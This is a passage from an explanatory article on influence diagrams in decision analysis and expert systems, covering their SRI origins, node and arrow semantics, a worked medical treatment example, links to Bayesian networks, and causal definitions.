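# Influence diagrams: representing decisions under uncertainty and building expert systems

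## Decisions under uncertainty and the origin of the diagram

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the choices someone can make, the uncertain quantities that bear on those choices, and the value that person puts on the possible outcomes. Its arrows show what depends on what, and what the person will know when choosing. A computer can work out the best choice from the graph and its accompanying tables of probabilities and values.

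Ronald Howard and James Matheson, working with colleagues at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), invented the influence diagram in the 1970s. They needed it for problems too large to draw as a decision tree, in which every possible sequence of choices and events has its own branch. In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers began using it to build programs that give expert advice on diseases or machine faults.

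### A physician's problem

*Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) compares the two kinds of drawing using a small medical case that contains nearly every idea behind the influence diagram. A physician suspects that a patient has a disease, D. The disease causes a pathological state, P, which in turn causes a symptom, S. The physician can see whether the patient has S, but not D or P, and must decide whether to treat based on S alone.

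Among patients like this one, 10% have D. The pathological state P occurs in 80% of patients with D and 15% of patients without it. The symptom occurs in 70% of patients with P and 20% of patients without it.

How well things turn out depends on the treatment decision, on D and on P. Shenoy scores the eight combinations from 0 (worst) to 10 (best):

| | D and P both present | P present, D absent | D present, P absent | D and P both absent |
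|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The treatment acts on both D and P, so treating a patient who has P without the disease is still better than not treating. The symptom has no column because it matters to the physician only as evidence about D and P.

### Probability

Decision analysts read the probabilities in the physician's problem as degrees of belief. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz define a subjective probability as a person's degree of belief in a proposition, given what that person currently knows. On this reading, the 10% is how strongly the physician believes, before she has looked for the symptom, that the patient has D.

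The rival view treats a probability as a frequency in a long run of similar events, such as the share of heads in many coin tosses. The two views usually give similar answers when there is plenty of data, because the data outweigh the initial belief. They differ over one-off events. Henrion and colleagues give the example of someone discovering room-temperature superconductivity before the year 2000. A subjectivist will assign this a probability, but a frequentist won't, because the event belongs to no obvious series. The difference matters in practice because almost every real decision involves some quantity on which nobody has data, or on which data would cost too much, so the analyst has to ask an expert. D then has no single probability, because each physician may assign a different one.

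A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The 80% above is the conditional probability of the pathological state given the disease, written Pr(P | D) = 0.80.

The physician's difficulty is that her numbers run from cause to effect, D to P to S, while she has to reason from effect to cause. Bayes' theorem turns a conditional probability round:

Pr(D | P) = Pr(P | D) × Pr(D) / Pr(P)

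In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 would have D, and 80 of those would also have P. Of the 900 without D, 135 would have P. So 215 patients would have P, and 80 of them, about 37%, would have D. If the physician somehow learned that P was present, her belief in D should rise from 10% (the prior probability) to 37% (the posterior). Many people guess far higher because they focus on the 80% of patients with D who have P and forget how many patients don't have D.

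Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Shenoy assumes that D and S are conditionally independent given P. A physician who knows that P is present should give D a probability of 37%, and seeing the symptom should not change that, because D can produce S only through P. If she doesn't know whether P is present, seeing the symptom does change the probability she gives D, so conditional independence does not imply independence. The assumption also means that the expert has to supply only two probabilities for the symptom, one with P and one without, instead of four, one for each combination of D and P.

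Henrion and colleagues report that practicing analysts often consider the qualitative part of a model, which describes what depends on what, far more important than precision in the numbers. An influence diagram is largely a drawing of those dependencies.

### Utility and the best choice

The scores in the table are utilities, numbers that measure how desirable each outcome is to the decision maker. A utility takes into account everything she cares about, such as money, pain or years of life. It can also reflect her attitude to risk. If she prefers a sure $400 to an even chance of $1,000, for example, her utility increases less than proportionally with money.

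The expected utility of an alternative is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In decision theory, the best alternative is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a perfect test had told the physician that the patient has D, and she knew nothing else. Treating would have an expected utility of 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 8 = 9.6, and not treating would have 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.2. If the test had ruled D out, the expected utilities would be 4.3 for treating and 8.8 for not treating. The right choice therefore depends on whether the patient has D, but the physician knows only about a symptom two causal steps away from it.

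The justification for maximizing this average is a set of axioms about consistent belief and preference. The axioms imply that anyone who accepts them has preferences that a single utility scale can represent, and ought to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Henrion and colleagues note that many people who examine the axioms find them compelling, though not all do. This normative theory concerns how people ought to choose. It describes their actual choices poorly, since psychologists have found pervasive and consistent biases in unaided judgment under uncertainty. Decision analysts consider those biases the best argument for decision analysis, much as people's poor mental arithmetic is the argument for using pocket calculators.

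### Decision analysis and expert systems

Decision analysis applies this theory to real decisions. It emerged in the 1960s, and by 1991, when Henrion and colleagues surveyed the field, large corporations routinely used it to plan capital spending and research. It breaks one hard judgment into several easier ones. The analyst asks the physician how common the disease is, how often it leads to the pathological state, and how bad it would be to leave a sick patient untreated, rather than asking directly whether patients with the symptom should get the treatment. The analyst then uses the theory to combine the answers. The result still depends on human judgment throughout, but the smaller judgments are easier to check.

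An expert system is a program that reasons about a limited domain at least as well as a human expert. Henrion and colleagues divide the work of a program that deals with diseases or faults into three tasks, which are finding the likely cause, deciding which further test is worth its cost, and choosing what to do. The physician's problem includes the first and third tasks, and would include the second if she could order a test for P.

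Decision analysis and expert systems research both tried to write down what an expert knows in a form that a machine could reason with. Both fields also trace partly to the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped found decision theory and develop the computer. But decision analysts went on to build models of particular high-stakes choices for the people who had to make them, while most builders of expert systems in the 1970s turned to if-then rules and lost interest in probability.

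Decision analysts had another reason to care about how a model looks on paper. According to Henrion and colleagues, practitioners discovered early that a client gains less from the recommended choice than from understanding why it is better than the alternatives and which assumptions it depends on. A client who cannot follow the model is unlikely to act on it.

### From the Persian Gulf to a technical report

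Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recalled in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree. At first, the analysts used the diagrams to get smaller trees that needed fewer probability assessments. As they worked, they found that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another.

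Shrinking a tree this way is called coalescence. In a large decision tree, the same subtree hangs from many branches, and an analyst who knows which quantities are independent of each other can merge the copies. In 1974 SRI worked on coalescence under a $155,000 contract from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, with Matheson in charge. Part of the work was to classify decision problems and the steps of analyzing them, in preparation for building a set of computer aids. In that November's progress report, *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, Miller (1974) called coalescence the key to solving large problems and listed an internal memorandum from October 1974, "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams", among the references.

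According to the same report, SRI's analysts had reviewed more than fifty of their projects and judged that structuring the problem and evaluating complex models were among the hardest parts, and the most likely to benefit from automation. They had worked out that even three uncertain quantities can be related in 18 different ways. Existing tree programs made the user calculate the probabilities inside the tree by hand. A colleague had designed a language for telling a computer which applications of Bayes' theorem to carry out, but using it required a high level of competence, and Miller conceded that the group had "not yet reached the goal of a simple, direct specification" that a non-technical decision maker could use. An influence diagram is a reasonable answer to this problem because the user can draw the dependencies in whichever direction comes naturally, and the computer can reverse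 them.

The DARPA contract led to a 1976 report, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, by Miller, Miley Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Thomas Rice. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter credits that report and Howard and Matheson's later paper with first fully describing the idea of using a directed graph to break a large probability distribution into small pieces. Shachter traces the idea itself to earlier work by Sewall Wright in 1921 and 1934 and by I. J. Good in 1961.

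SRI continued to use decision trees for a time. In *Decision Structuring Aid*, Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues (1977) designed a program to help naval commanders set up their decisions. They again named model building as the most difficult and time-consuming part of decision analysis, and their program expanded a decision tree by prompting the commander for events he might have overlooked.

Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, dates the introduction of influence diagrams to the late 1970s, while Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date their invention to the mid-1970s. The 1974 memorandum shows that at least the name was in use inside SRI by then, so the later date makes sense only as the time when the diagrams began to circulate more widely.

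Howard and Matheson's own account of influence diagrams circulated slowly. They wrote *Influence Diagrams* as a technical report in 1981 and reprinted it in 1984 in a collection of papers on decision analysis, but it did not appear in a journal until *Decision Analysis* published it in 2005. Horvitz, who edited that issue, explained that readers had until then gone to varying amounts of trouble to find the 1981 original.

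In *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson (2005) present the diagram as a formal description of a problem that a computer can use but that is also "easily understood by people in all walks of life". The same drawing can begin as a rough sketch of what matters and become a complete quantitative model once the numbers are added. In their retrospective, they add that the diagram replaced an awkward conversion between two kinds of tree. "Nature's tree" follows the order in which an expert can most easily give probabilities, and the decision tree follows the order in which the decision maker finds things out. For the physician, nature's tree would start with D and the decision tree with S.

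Influence diagrams took longer to fulfil their promise for computers. In *Influence Diagrams* (2005), the computer scientist Judea Pearl complained that the original version lacked the formal underpinning that automated reasoning needed. It also lacked a solution method. As Shenoy points out, its inventors proposed it only for representing problems, so an analyst who wanted an answer had to turn the diagram into a decision tree until Scott Olmsted and Ross Shachter devised ways to solve it directly.

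## What the nodes and arrows mean

An influence diagram has up to four kinds of node. A chance node, usually drawn as an oval, represents an uncertain quantity, such as whether a patient has a disease. A deterministic node, drawn as a double oval, represents a quantity that follows exactly from others, such as a hospital bill calculated from a list of procedures. A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, represents the alternatives available to the decision maker. The value node, often drawn as a diamond, represents the decision maker's utilities.

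If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it enters. In *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011) call arrows into chance nodes conditional, arrows into value nodes functional and arrows into decision nodes informational.

| Arrow into a | Meaning |
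|---|---|
| chance node | the probabilities of this quantity may differ with the parent's value |
| deterministic node | the parent is an input to the formula for this quantity |
| decision node | the decision maker will know the parent's value when she chooses |
| value node | the parent is an input to the utility function |

### The physician's diagram

The diagram of the physician's problem has five nodes: ovals for the disease D, the pathological state P and the symptom S, a rectangle T for the choice of treatment, and a diamond U for utility. Four of the six arrows form a chain, D → P → S → T → U. The other two run from D to U and from P to U.

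The arrow from D to P means that the physician's probability for P may depend on whether the patient has D. It is 80% if the patient has D and 15% if not. Likewise, the probability for S is 70% if the patient has P and 20% if not. No arrow enters D, so it has only a prior probability, 10%. The arrow from S to T is an information arrow. Because it is the only arrow into T, the physician will know only about the symptom when she chooses. The three arrows into U mean that utility depends on the treatment, the disease and the pathological state, which gives the eight scores in Shenoy's table.

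The arrow into T shows only what the physician will have seen before choosing a treatment. D comes first in the chain, but the physician never finds out whether the patient has the disease, so the chain is not a flow chart. Shachter makes the same point with a vacation. The weather affects the forecast, and the traveler sees the forecast before booking. The booking is therefore downstream of the weather, but she still books without knowing what the weather will be. The arrows into a decision also don't show everything the right choice depends on, since the right treatment depends on every number in the diagram.

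An arrow between two chance nodes need not run from cause to effect. The physician could draw it from P to D, store the 37% there, and describe the same beliefs. According to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, Howard came to prefer the word "relevance" to "influence", because the arrow means only that knowing one event is relevant to knowing the other. The decision maker draws an arrow from a decision, by contrast, because she thinks her choice will change something.

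Missing arrows are more informative than the ones present, though beginners tend to look at the latter. An arrow from D to S would commit the physician to very little, since she could still enter the same probabilities for patients with and without D. Leaving it out commits her to the conditional independence of D and S given P, whatever numbers she later enters. In Shachter's example of an arrow between two independent variables, someone wins a prize if two fair coins match. Both coins have arrows to the prize, but seeing only one coin doesn't change the chance of winning.

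A wrong independence assumption can be expensive. For years the accepted model of contract bidding, published in 1956, assumed that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. This was wrong because competitors make their own estimates, so a company that outbids all of them has probably overestimated. Analysts found the error in 1971, after it had cost oil companies many millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases. Shachter finds it disturbing that the mistake went unnoticed in the mathematics for so long, when a diagram would have made it easy to see.

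### Strategies and expected utility

Formally, an influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes contain data. Each chance or decision node has a list of possible values. Each chance node X also has a table of probabilities Pr(X | parents of X), with one row for each combination of the parents' values. A deterministic node has a function instead of a table, and the value node has a function u that assigns a number to each combination of its parents' values. If there are several value nodes, such as one for the cost of a test and another for the benefit of treatment, the total utility is usually the sum of their values.

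A decision node has alternatives but no probabilities. What it needs is a policy, a rule that picks one alternative for each combination of the parents' values. A strategy is one policy for every decision. Shachter and Peot (2013), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, treat a decision with a settled policy as one more random variable, whose probability is 1 for the alternative that the policy picks. Once the strategy is settled, then, the diagram describes an ordinary probability distribution, and each strategy has an expected utility:

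EU(strategy) = Σ [ Pr(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | parents of xₙ) ] × u

The sum runs over every combination of values x₁, …, xₙ of the uncertain quantities, with the decisions set by the strategy. Poole and Mackworth (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 9.2*, describe it as a sum over possible worlds, each weighted by its probability. For the physician it becomes

EU = Σ Pr(D) × Pr(P | D) × Pr(S | P) × u(T, D, P)

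with T set by her policy for S. Suppose she treats exactly those patients who have the symptom. The world in which D, P and S are all present has probability 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.056. She treats, the utility is 10, and this world contributes 0.56. The eight worlds together give

0.560 + 0 + 0.032 + 0.016 + 0.567 + 0.081 + 0.612 + 6.120 = 7.988

More than three quarters of the total comes from the last world, in which a healthy patient has no symptom and the physician leaves him alone. With one yes-or-no observation and two alternatives she has only four possible policies:

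| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Treat only patients with S | 7.988 |
| Treat nobody | 7.940 |
| Treat everybody | 4.830 |
| Treat only patients without S | 4.782 |

So she should treat patients who have the symptom, though treating nobody is almost as good. Comparing every policy works here because there are so few. With five yes-or-no symptoms there would be 2³² policies, or more than four billion.

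### When a diagram is well formed

The formula gives sensible answers only if the diagram meets certain conditions, one of which is that no path of arrows leads back to its starting node. Without such cycles, an analyst can list the nodes so that parents always come before their children, and ask the expert about each in turn. Henrion and colleagues point out that multiplying the answers then always gives a complete and consistent probability distribution.

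A cycle removes that guarantee. Suppose the physician drew arrows both ways between D and P and filled in both tables correctly. The probability of P is 80% with D and 15% without it, and the probability of D is 37% with P and about 2.5% without it. Multiplying the two tables' entries for each of the four combinations of D and P and adding the results gives about 1.23, but probabilities must add up to 1.

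People are tempted to draw cycles when they represent feedback. For instance, prices affect the quantity that firms produce, and the quantity affects prices. Shachter gives each period its own nodes, so that this month's price affects next month's quantity. If a cycle passes through a decision, the analyst has usually made a mistake about time. In one of Shachter's diagrams, a patient with suspected herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, must decide whether to take a drug with serious side effects. Treatment affects recovery, but an arrow back from recovery to treatment would mean that she knew whether she had recovered before she decided whether to take the drug.

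An influence diagram is drawn from one decision maker's point of view. Rectangles represent the choices she controls, while other people's choices are chance nodes, drawn as ovals. Treatment is a decision for a patient considering a screening test, but Shachter makes it a chance node for the clinic that offers the test, because someone else will choose the treatment. If the clinic drew a rectangle instead, the calculation would use the treatment the clinic likes best, as if the patient were certain to pick it.

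The decisions must also come in a fixed order, which Bielza and colleagues express as a requirement that one directed path pass through all of them. If two decisions had no order, it would be unclear whether the result of one would be available when making the other, and neither policy would have definite inputs. Choosing which of two tests to run first is a problem of this kind and needs an extended diagram. Chance nodes need no such order, so the physician's diagram does not specify whether she would eventually learn about D or P first, which makes no difference to her choice.

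The last condition is no-forgetting. The textbook section *Sequential Decisions* defines it to mean that if one decision comes before another, the earlier decision and all its parents are parents of the later one. Suppose the physician sees whether the patient has the symptom, decides whether to order a laboratory test for P, and then decides about treatment. Under no-forgetting, the parents of the treatment decision are the symptom, the decision to test and the test result. To keep the drawing readable, analysts often leave out the arrows this rule implies, so the reader has to supply them.

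If the physician forgot the symptom before choosing the treatment, a positive result would be stronger evidence of disease when she tests only patients with the symptom than when she tests everyone. Her best rule for treating would therefore depend on her rule for testing, and vice versa. With no-forgetting, she can first work out the best treatment for each combination of symptom and result, and then choose whom to test. Lauritzen and Nilsson drop the assumption for teams and for decision makers with limited memory, which makes the problem harder.

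### Relation, function and number

Howard and Matheson distinguished three levels at which someone can specify a diagram. At the level of relation, the diagram has only nodes and arrows, and the physician says only that P depends on D. At the level of function, she describes the form of the dependence, for instance that D makes P more likely, or that the total cost is the sum of two bills. At the level of number, she gives the 80% and the 15%.

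Henrion and colleagues stress that each level can be complete without the next. An analyst and an expert can therefore agree on what depends on what before they discuss any probabilities. If they later disagree about the 80%, they can change it without redrawing the diagram.

### Reasoning with signs alone

Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, worked out how much can follow from a diagram at the level of function. He replaced the probability tables with signs. For yes-or-no quantities, A has a positive influence on B if B is at least as likely with A as without it, whatever else is true:

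Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | no A, x) for every x

Here x stands for any combination of the other circumstances. A negative influence reverses the inequality, a zero influence makes the two sides equal, and a question mark means the direction is unknown. The sign on an arrow into the value node likewise shows whether the parent raises or lowers utility.

The physician's diagram has a plus on the arrow from D to P and another on the arrow from P to S. Since D affects S only through P,

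Pr(S | D) − Pr(S | no D) = [Pr(P | D) − Pr(P | no D)] × [Pr(S | P) − Pr(S | no P)]

With her numbers this is 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.325, so the symptom is 32.5 percentage points more common among patients with the disease. Even without the numbers, we know the difference cannot be negative, because neither factor is negative. Signs along a chain therefore multiply as in arithmetic. Reversing an arrow between two chance nodes keeps its sign, so if the disease makes the symptom more likely, observing the symptom makes the disease more likely.

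When two parallel paths lead from one node to another, their signs add. Two pluses make a plus, but a plus and a minus make a question mark.

| Signs | In a chain | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and − | − | ? |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| − and 0 | 0 | − |
| + or − with ? | ? | ? |
| 0 and ? | 0 | ? |

A treatment can make a cure more likely but also have unpleasant side effects. It affects utility positively through the cure and negatively through the side effects. The total effect could be positive or negative, because the signs don't show how large each effect is. A near-certain cure outweighs a brief headache, but a slightly better chance of a cure may not outweigh a stroke. The physician has a similar difficulty, because treating raises utility if the patient has D or P and lowers it if he has neither.

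Signs can still rule out bad plans. Wellman's example, which uses no numbers, has a patient who may have a disease, a treatment like the one just described, and a test that gives some indication of the disease but carries a risk of complications. The physician can test or not, and can treat always, never, only after a positive result or only after a negative one, which makes eight strategies. Two of them make no sense because they depend on the result of a test that was not done.

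Testing and then never treating is worse than doing neither, and testing and then always treating is worse than treating without a test, because in both cases the test adds risk without changing the patient's care. This is true however common the disease is.

Testing and treating only the patients with negative results is harder to rule out, because no single alternative beats it in every case. If the test misses most cases of the disease and the treatment is nearly harmless, treating the negatives can even be better than treating the positives. Wellman rules it out by comparing it with a lottery. Suppose the physician skips the test and treats at random, with a probability equal to the test's rate of false negatives among the sick. She then treats the same share of sick patients as before. She treats no more of the healthy ones, because a healthy patient is at least as likely as a sick one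 to test negative, and nobody suffers complications from the test. So the lottery is better, and since a lottery can't be better than the best of the plans it mixes, either treating everybody or treating nobody, without a test, must also be better.

The three remaining strategies are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat patients who test positive. A sensible physician would consider these three, and choosing among them requires numbers. Wellman argues that a program that rejects "test but do not treat" because its expected utility was lower is "missing the point", since no numbers in the model could have made that plan the best choice. An explanation that uses only the signs of influences is also easier for a physician to check.

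### A patient with heart disease

Henrion and colleagues draw a larger diagram for a patient who may need coronary bypass surgery. Two of its eleven nodes are decisions: whether to have an angiogram, which produces an image of the arteries, and whether to have the operation. The main uncertainty is coronary artery disease, which nobody observes directly. It affects the patient's present chest pain, the result of the angiogram, the chance of a heart attack and any future chest pain.

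Information arrows run from chest pain and the test result to the surgery decision, so the patient will know both when he decides. But he may have skipped the angiogram, in which case he has no test result. Shachter handles the same situation in his encephalitis diagram by giving the test result an extra value, "not available".

The value node's three parents are the patient's remaining years of life, the quality of that life, and cost. His remaining years depend on whether he has a heart attack and on the operation, because the operation itself can kill him. Cost is a deterministic node, calculated by adding the bills for the angiogram, the surgery and any hospital stay after a heart attack. The patient is uncertain about the cost only because he doesn't know whether he will have a heart attack.

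Signs cannot determine whether he should have the operation. It costs money and carries a risk of death, while its possible benefits reach the value node by other paths. The answer depends on how the utility function trades off these effects for this patient.

Before anyone assigns a probability, each quantity needs a list of values that covers every case without overlap. Henrion and colleagues give chest pain at a set level of exertion the values "none", "mild discomfort" and "crushing sensation". At the level of number, the table for chest pain might include a probability of 0.25 for mild discomfort in a patient with disease in one vessel.

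The missing arrows between the effects of the disease represent the diagram's strongest assumption. They mean that if a doctor knew exactly how far the disease had progressed, knowing about the patient's current chest pain would not improve her estimate of his heart attack risk. A cardiologist might disagree because she thinks crushing pain is a bad sign even when she has already seen the patient's arteries. She would then have to add an arrow from chest pain to heart attack and, because chest pain has three possible values, supply three times as many probabilities for the heart attack.

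## Influence diagrams and Bayesian networks

If the physician deletes the treatment decision T and the value node U from her diagram, along with every arrow that touches them, three ovals remain, connected as D → P → S. They form a Bayesian network, a graph of chance nodes only. The network still represents everything she believes about the disease, but not her options or preferences. She can use it to calculate that a patient with the symptom has a 19.5% chance of having the disease, but not to decide whether that chance is high enough to justify treatment.

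Deleting a decision is harder when other variables depend on it. In the diagram for bypass surgery, the patient's remaining years depend on whether he has the operation, so deleting that decision would remove an input from their probability table. The analyst first has to choose a policy for the operation, which turns the decision node (a rectangle) into a chance node (an oval).

### Factoring the joint distribution

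A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values. Three yes-or-no quantities have eight combinations, and since the probabilities add up to 1, an expert who knew nothing about the structure of the problem would have to supply seven of them. The rules of probability always allow her to write the distribution as a product:

Pr(D, P, S) = Pr(D) × Pr(P | D) × Pr(S | D, P)

This saves nothing yet, because the three factors need one, two and four numbers. The independence of D and S given P cuts the last factor to Pr(S | P) and the total to five. The same step works for any Bayesian network. With parents listed before their children, each condition shrinks to the parents alone, which leaves the product that weights each utility in the formula for expected utility:

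Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The saving is small when seven numbers become five, but it is much larger with thirty yes-or-no quantities. The full distribution then needs more than a billion numbers, while a network in which no node has more than three parents needs at most 240.

### Reading independence from the graph

Henrion and colleagues use a network about sneezing. A nearby cat can bring on an allergy attack, and either an allergy attack or a cold can cause sneezing. The arrows are cat → allergy attack → sneezing ← cold. The network needs eight numbers instead of fifteen. Unlike the physician's chain, it has two arrows that meet at a common effect.

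Three nodes in a row can have their arrows arranged in three ways. The information that one outer node provides about the other depends on the arrangement and on whether the middle node's value is known. The second example below adds a laboratory test for P to the physician's network.

| Pattern | Example | Middle node unknown | Middle node known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | D → P → S | outer nodes may be dependent | independent |
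| Common cause | S ← P → laboratory result | may be dependent | independent |
| Common effect | cold → sneezing ← allergy attack | independent | may be dependent |

The common effect is the surprising case. Suppose 10% of people have a cold and 10% have an allergy attack, and that either one always makes a person sneeze and nothing else does. Then 19% of people are sneezing, and 10 out of 19 of them, or 53%, have a cold. Suppose also that one person in five is near a cat, and that allergy attacks strike 40% of those people and 2.5% of everyone else. Near a cat, 46% of people are sneezing, but still 10% have a cold. So if a doctor sees someone sneeze and then notices a cat, her probability for a cold should drop from 53% to 22%. If she learns there is no cat, it should rise to 82%.

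This is called explaining away. The cat has no effect on colds, and seeing it before anyone sneezes should leave the probability of a cold at 10%. The cat matters only because it accounts for the sneezing, which until then was the doctor's evidence for a cold.

Longer paths combine these patterns. A node with a known value blocks any path on which it is a link in a chain or a common cause. A common effect blocks a path unless its value or that of something downstream is known. If every path between two quantities is blocked, the quantities are independent given what is known. A computer can run this test, called d-separation, using only the graph, without any numbers.

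Each node has a Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Someone who knows the values of all the nodes in the blanket can learn nothing more about the original node from the rest of the network. For example, the Markov blanket of "cold" contains sneezing and the allergy attack. Once the doctor knows whether each of these occurred, learning about the cat doesn't change the probability of a cold.

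### Turning a diagram into a Bayesian network

Software for Bayesian networks calculates probabilities but does not recommend decisions. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 2013), a paper from a 1988 workshop, showed how to get recommendations from such software by rewriting a decision problem as a series of questions about probability. For the physician, the method works as follows.

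1. Record that she will know S when she chooses T, then delete the arrow from S to T.
2. Make T a chance node, and give "treat" and "do not treat" any probabilities above 0 that add up to 1. Their size doesn't matter, because step 4 sets T to a definite alternative every time.
3. Replace U with a chance node V that is either true or false and has the same parents. Its probability of being true is the old utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

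   Pr(V = true | T, D, P) = (u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

The physician's scores run from 0 to 10, so she divides each by 10 to get the probability that V is true. Treating a patient who has P without D scored 6, which gives V a 60% chance of being true. She then enters what she has seen and one of the alternatives into the network, and computes the probability that V is true. She does the same for the other alternative and picks the one with the higher probability.

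| | Pr(V = true) if she treats | Pr(V = true) if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the symptom | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Patient does not | 0.442 | 0.898 |

She should treat the patients who have the symptom, as before. Multiplying the probabilities by 10 turns them back into expected utilities. Averaging the best entry in each row, weighted by the share of patients with the symptom (30.75%) and without it, gives 7.988, the same result as comparing whole policies.

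The method works because V behaves like a lottery. An outcome with a utility of 6 on this scale is, by definition, equivalent to a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The overall probability of V is then an average of the rescaled utilities, weighted by the probabilities of D and P. The method also handles negative utilities. In Cooper's example, utilities run from −3 to 7 and the better action makes V true with probability 0.51, so its expected utility is 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1.

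The conversion let builders of decision programs use any method for Bayesian networks, including approximate ones. Approximate methods are useful because exact calculation in these networks is NP-hard, so no exact method is likely to be fast on every network. Some approximate methods give an upper and a lower bound and narrow the gap as they run. A program can stop once the lower bound for one alternative exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. For a patient without the symptom, crude bounds would be enough, because the alternatives' values, 0.898 and 0.442, are far apart. For a patient with the symptom, the program would have to run much longer to separate 0.576 from 0.560, though a physician who guessed instead of waiting would lose little.

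With several decisions, Cooper's procedure works through the possible choices and observations one after another, so in effect it builds and solves a decision tree. In 1992, Shachter and Peot reduced the number of questions to one per decision. They give the alternatives equal probabilities, whatever the physician has seen, and then treat V as if someone had observed it to be true. For the physician, a single query returns four probabilities:

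| Given that V is true | She treated | She did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the symptom | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| Patient does not | 24.0% | 48.7% |

In each row, the more probable alternative is the right choice. The method assumes a good outcome and calculates what the physician probably did. Since both alternatives started out equally likely, the one that is more probable given a good outcome is also more likely to lead to one. If there is more than one decision, the program solves the last one first, enters the resulting policy as a probability table, and moves back to the one before. Shachter and Peot also adapted the fastest inference algorithms of the time so that a single pass could solve every decision.

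Zhang (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams*, a paper from 1998, made each query smaller. Under the earlier scheme, every query concerned the whole network. Zhang's method separates the part of the network that matters to the last decision, solves it, and replaces it with a value node that holds the best achievable expected utility for each state of information. It then repeats the procedure on the remaining network. For example, a physician might treat a chronic illness for two years and examine the patient thoroughly at the start of the second. If the examination reveals everything relevant about the patient's condition, the second year's choice doesn't depend on the first year's events, so its query can omit them. The method also allows several value nodes, which the earlier conversions did not. Zhang showed that, with a suitable inference algorithm, the method is at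 most a constant factor slower than the best direct method, and argued that it is usually faster.

### The dispute over credit

In 2005, *Decision Analysis* published two opposing views of how much influence diagrams had affected artificial intelligence. Pearl lists four features that make graphs useful for automated reasoning: they store probabilities in separate modules, can be constructed systematically, make independence explicit, and permit efficient inference. He argues that these features defined Bayesian networks from the start, but that the original influence diagrams lacked a formal basis for them and so had "only mild influence" on automated reasoning. Craig Boutilier's companion article, *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, credits Howard and Matheson's paper with a "substantial impact" on AI research, both as a model of decision making under uncertainty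 and in less direct ways.

Howard and Matheson, who invented influence diagrams, called them a ubiquitous tool for representing uncertain situations. They stressed that the same diagram can be used to communicate, assess probabilities and compute. Horvitz added that AI researchers had used influence diagrams in theoretical work on causation and in building automated decision systems.

Pearl has the stronger case on inference, since his research produced the d-separation test and an efficient message-passing algorithm. He came to Bayesian networks by a different route, after reading a 1976 paper by the psychologist David Rumelhart on how readers combine clues from the page with expectations about its meaning. Most AI researchers in the 1980s left decisions and values out of their networks, and in 1992 Shachter and Peot still thought it "most unfortunate" that most inference systems could not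 make decisions.

But one line of inference research did begin with influence diagrams. Shachter's 1986 paper *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (Shachter, 2013) set out to use them to calculate any conditional probability from a probabilistic model, which is the basic task for a Bayesian network. Cooper's conversion built on Shachter's results. "Mild" therefore understates the debt to influence diagrams in research on decisions and, to a lesser extent, in research on inference.

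### When an arrow means a cause

The physician can draw the arrow between D and P in either direction and describe the same beliefs. So if physicians only observed their patients, no number of patient records could provide evidence for one direction over the other.

Whether D causes P or P causes D matters when someone acts on P. Suppose a new drug prevents P. If D causes P, 10% of the patients who take the drug will still have D. If P causes D, the drug will cut that to 2.5%, the rate of D among patients without P. Merely learning that a patient doesn't have P should lower the physician's probability for D to 2.5% in either case. A physician who believes that D causes P can still draw P → D, but when she adds the drug as a decision, she needs an extra arrow from the drug to D, because the drug changes the probability of D when P is absent.

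In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, a paper from 1995, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) define causes in terms of decisions. They start from Leonard Savage's formulation of decision theory, in which the chosen alternative and the state of the world together determine what happens. A state of the world therefore includes what would happen under each alternative. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, there are four possible states: he gets lung cancer only if he continues, only if he quits, in both cases, or in neither. He will never know for certain which state he was in, because he can't both quit and continue.

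A quantity is unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the decision maker considers possible, it has the same value whatever she chooses. Unresponsiveness is a stronger condition than probabilistic independence. For example, a gambler who bets on a fair coin has a 50% chance of winning whether she picks heads or tails, so winning is independent of her pick. But winning is still responsive to her pick, because whichever way the coin lands, her pick determines whether she wins.

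Now take a quantity x and a set of other quantities or decisions C. The causes of x are a minimal set C such that x can differ between two alternatives only if something in C differs too. In symbols, for every possible state s and any two alternatives a and b,

if C(s, a) = C(s, b), then x(s, a) = x(s, b)

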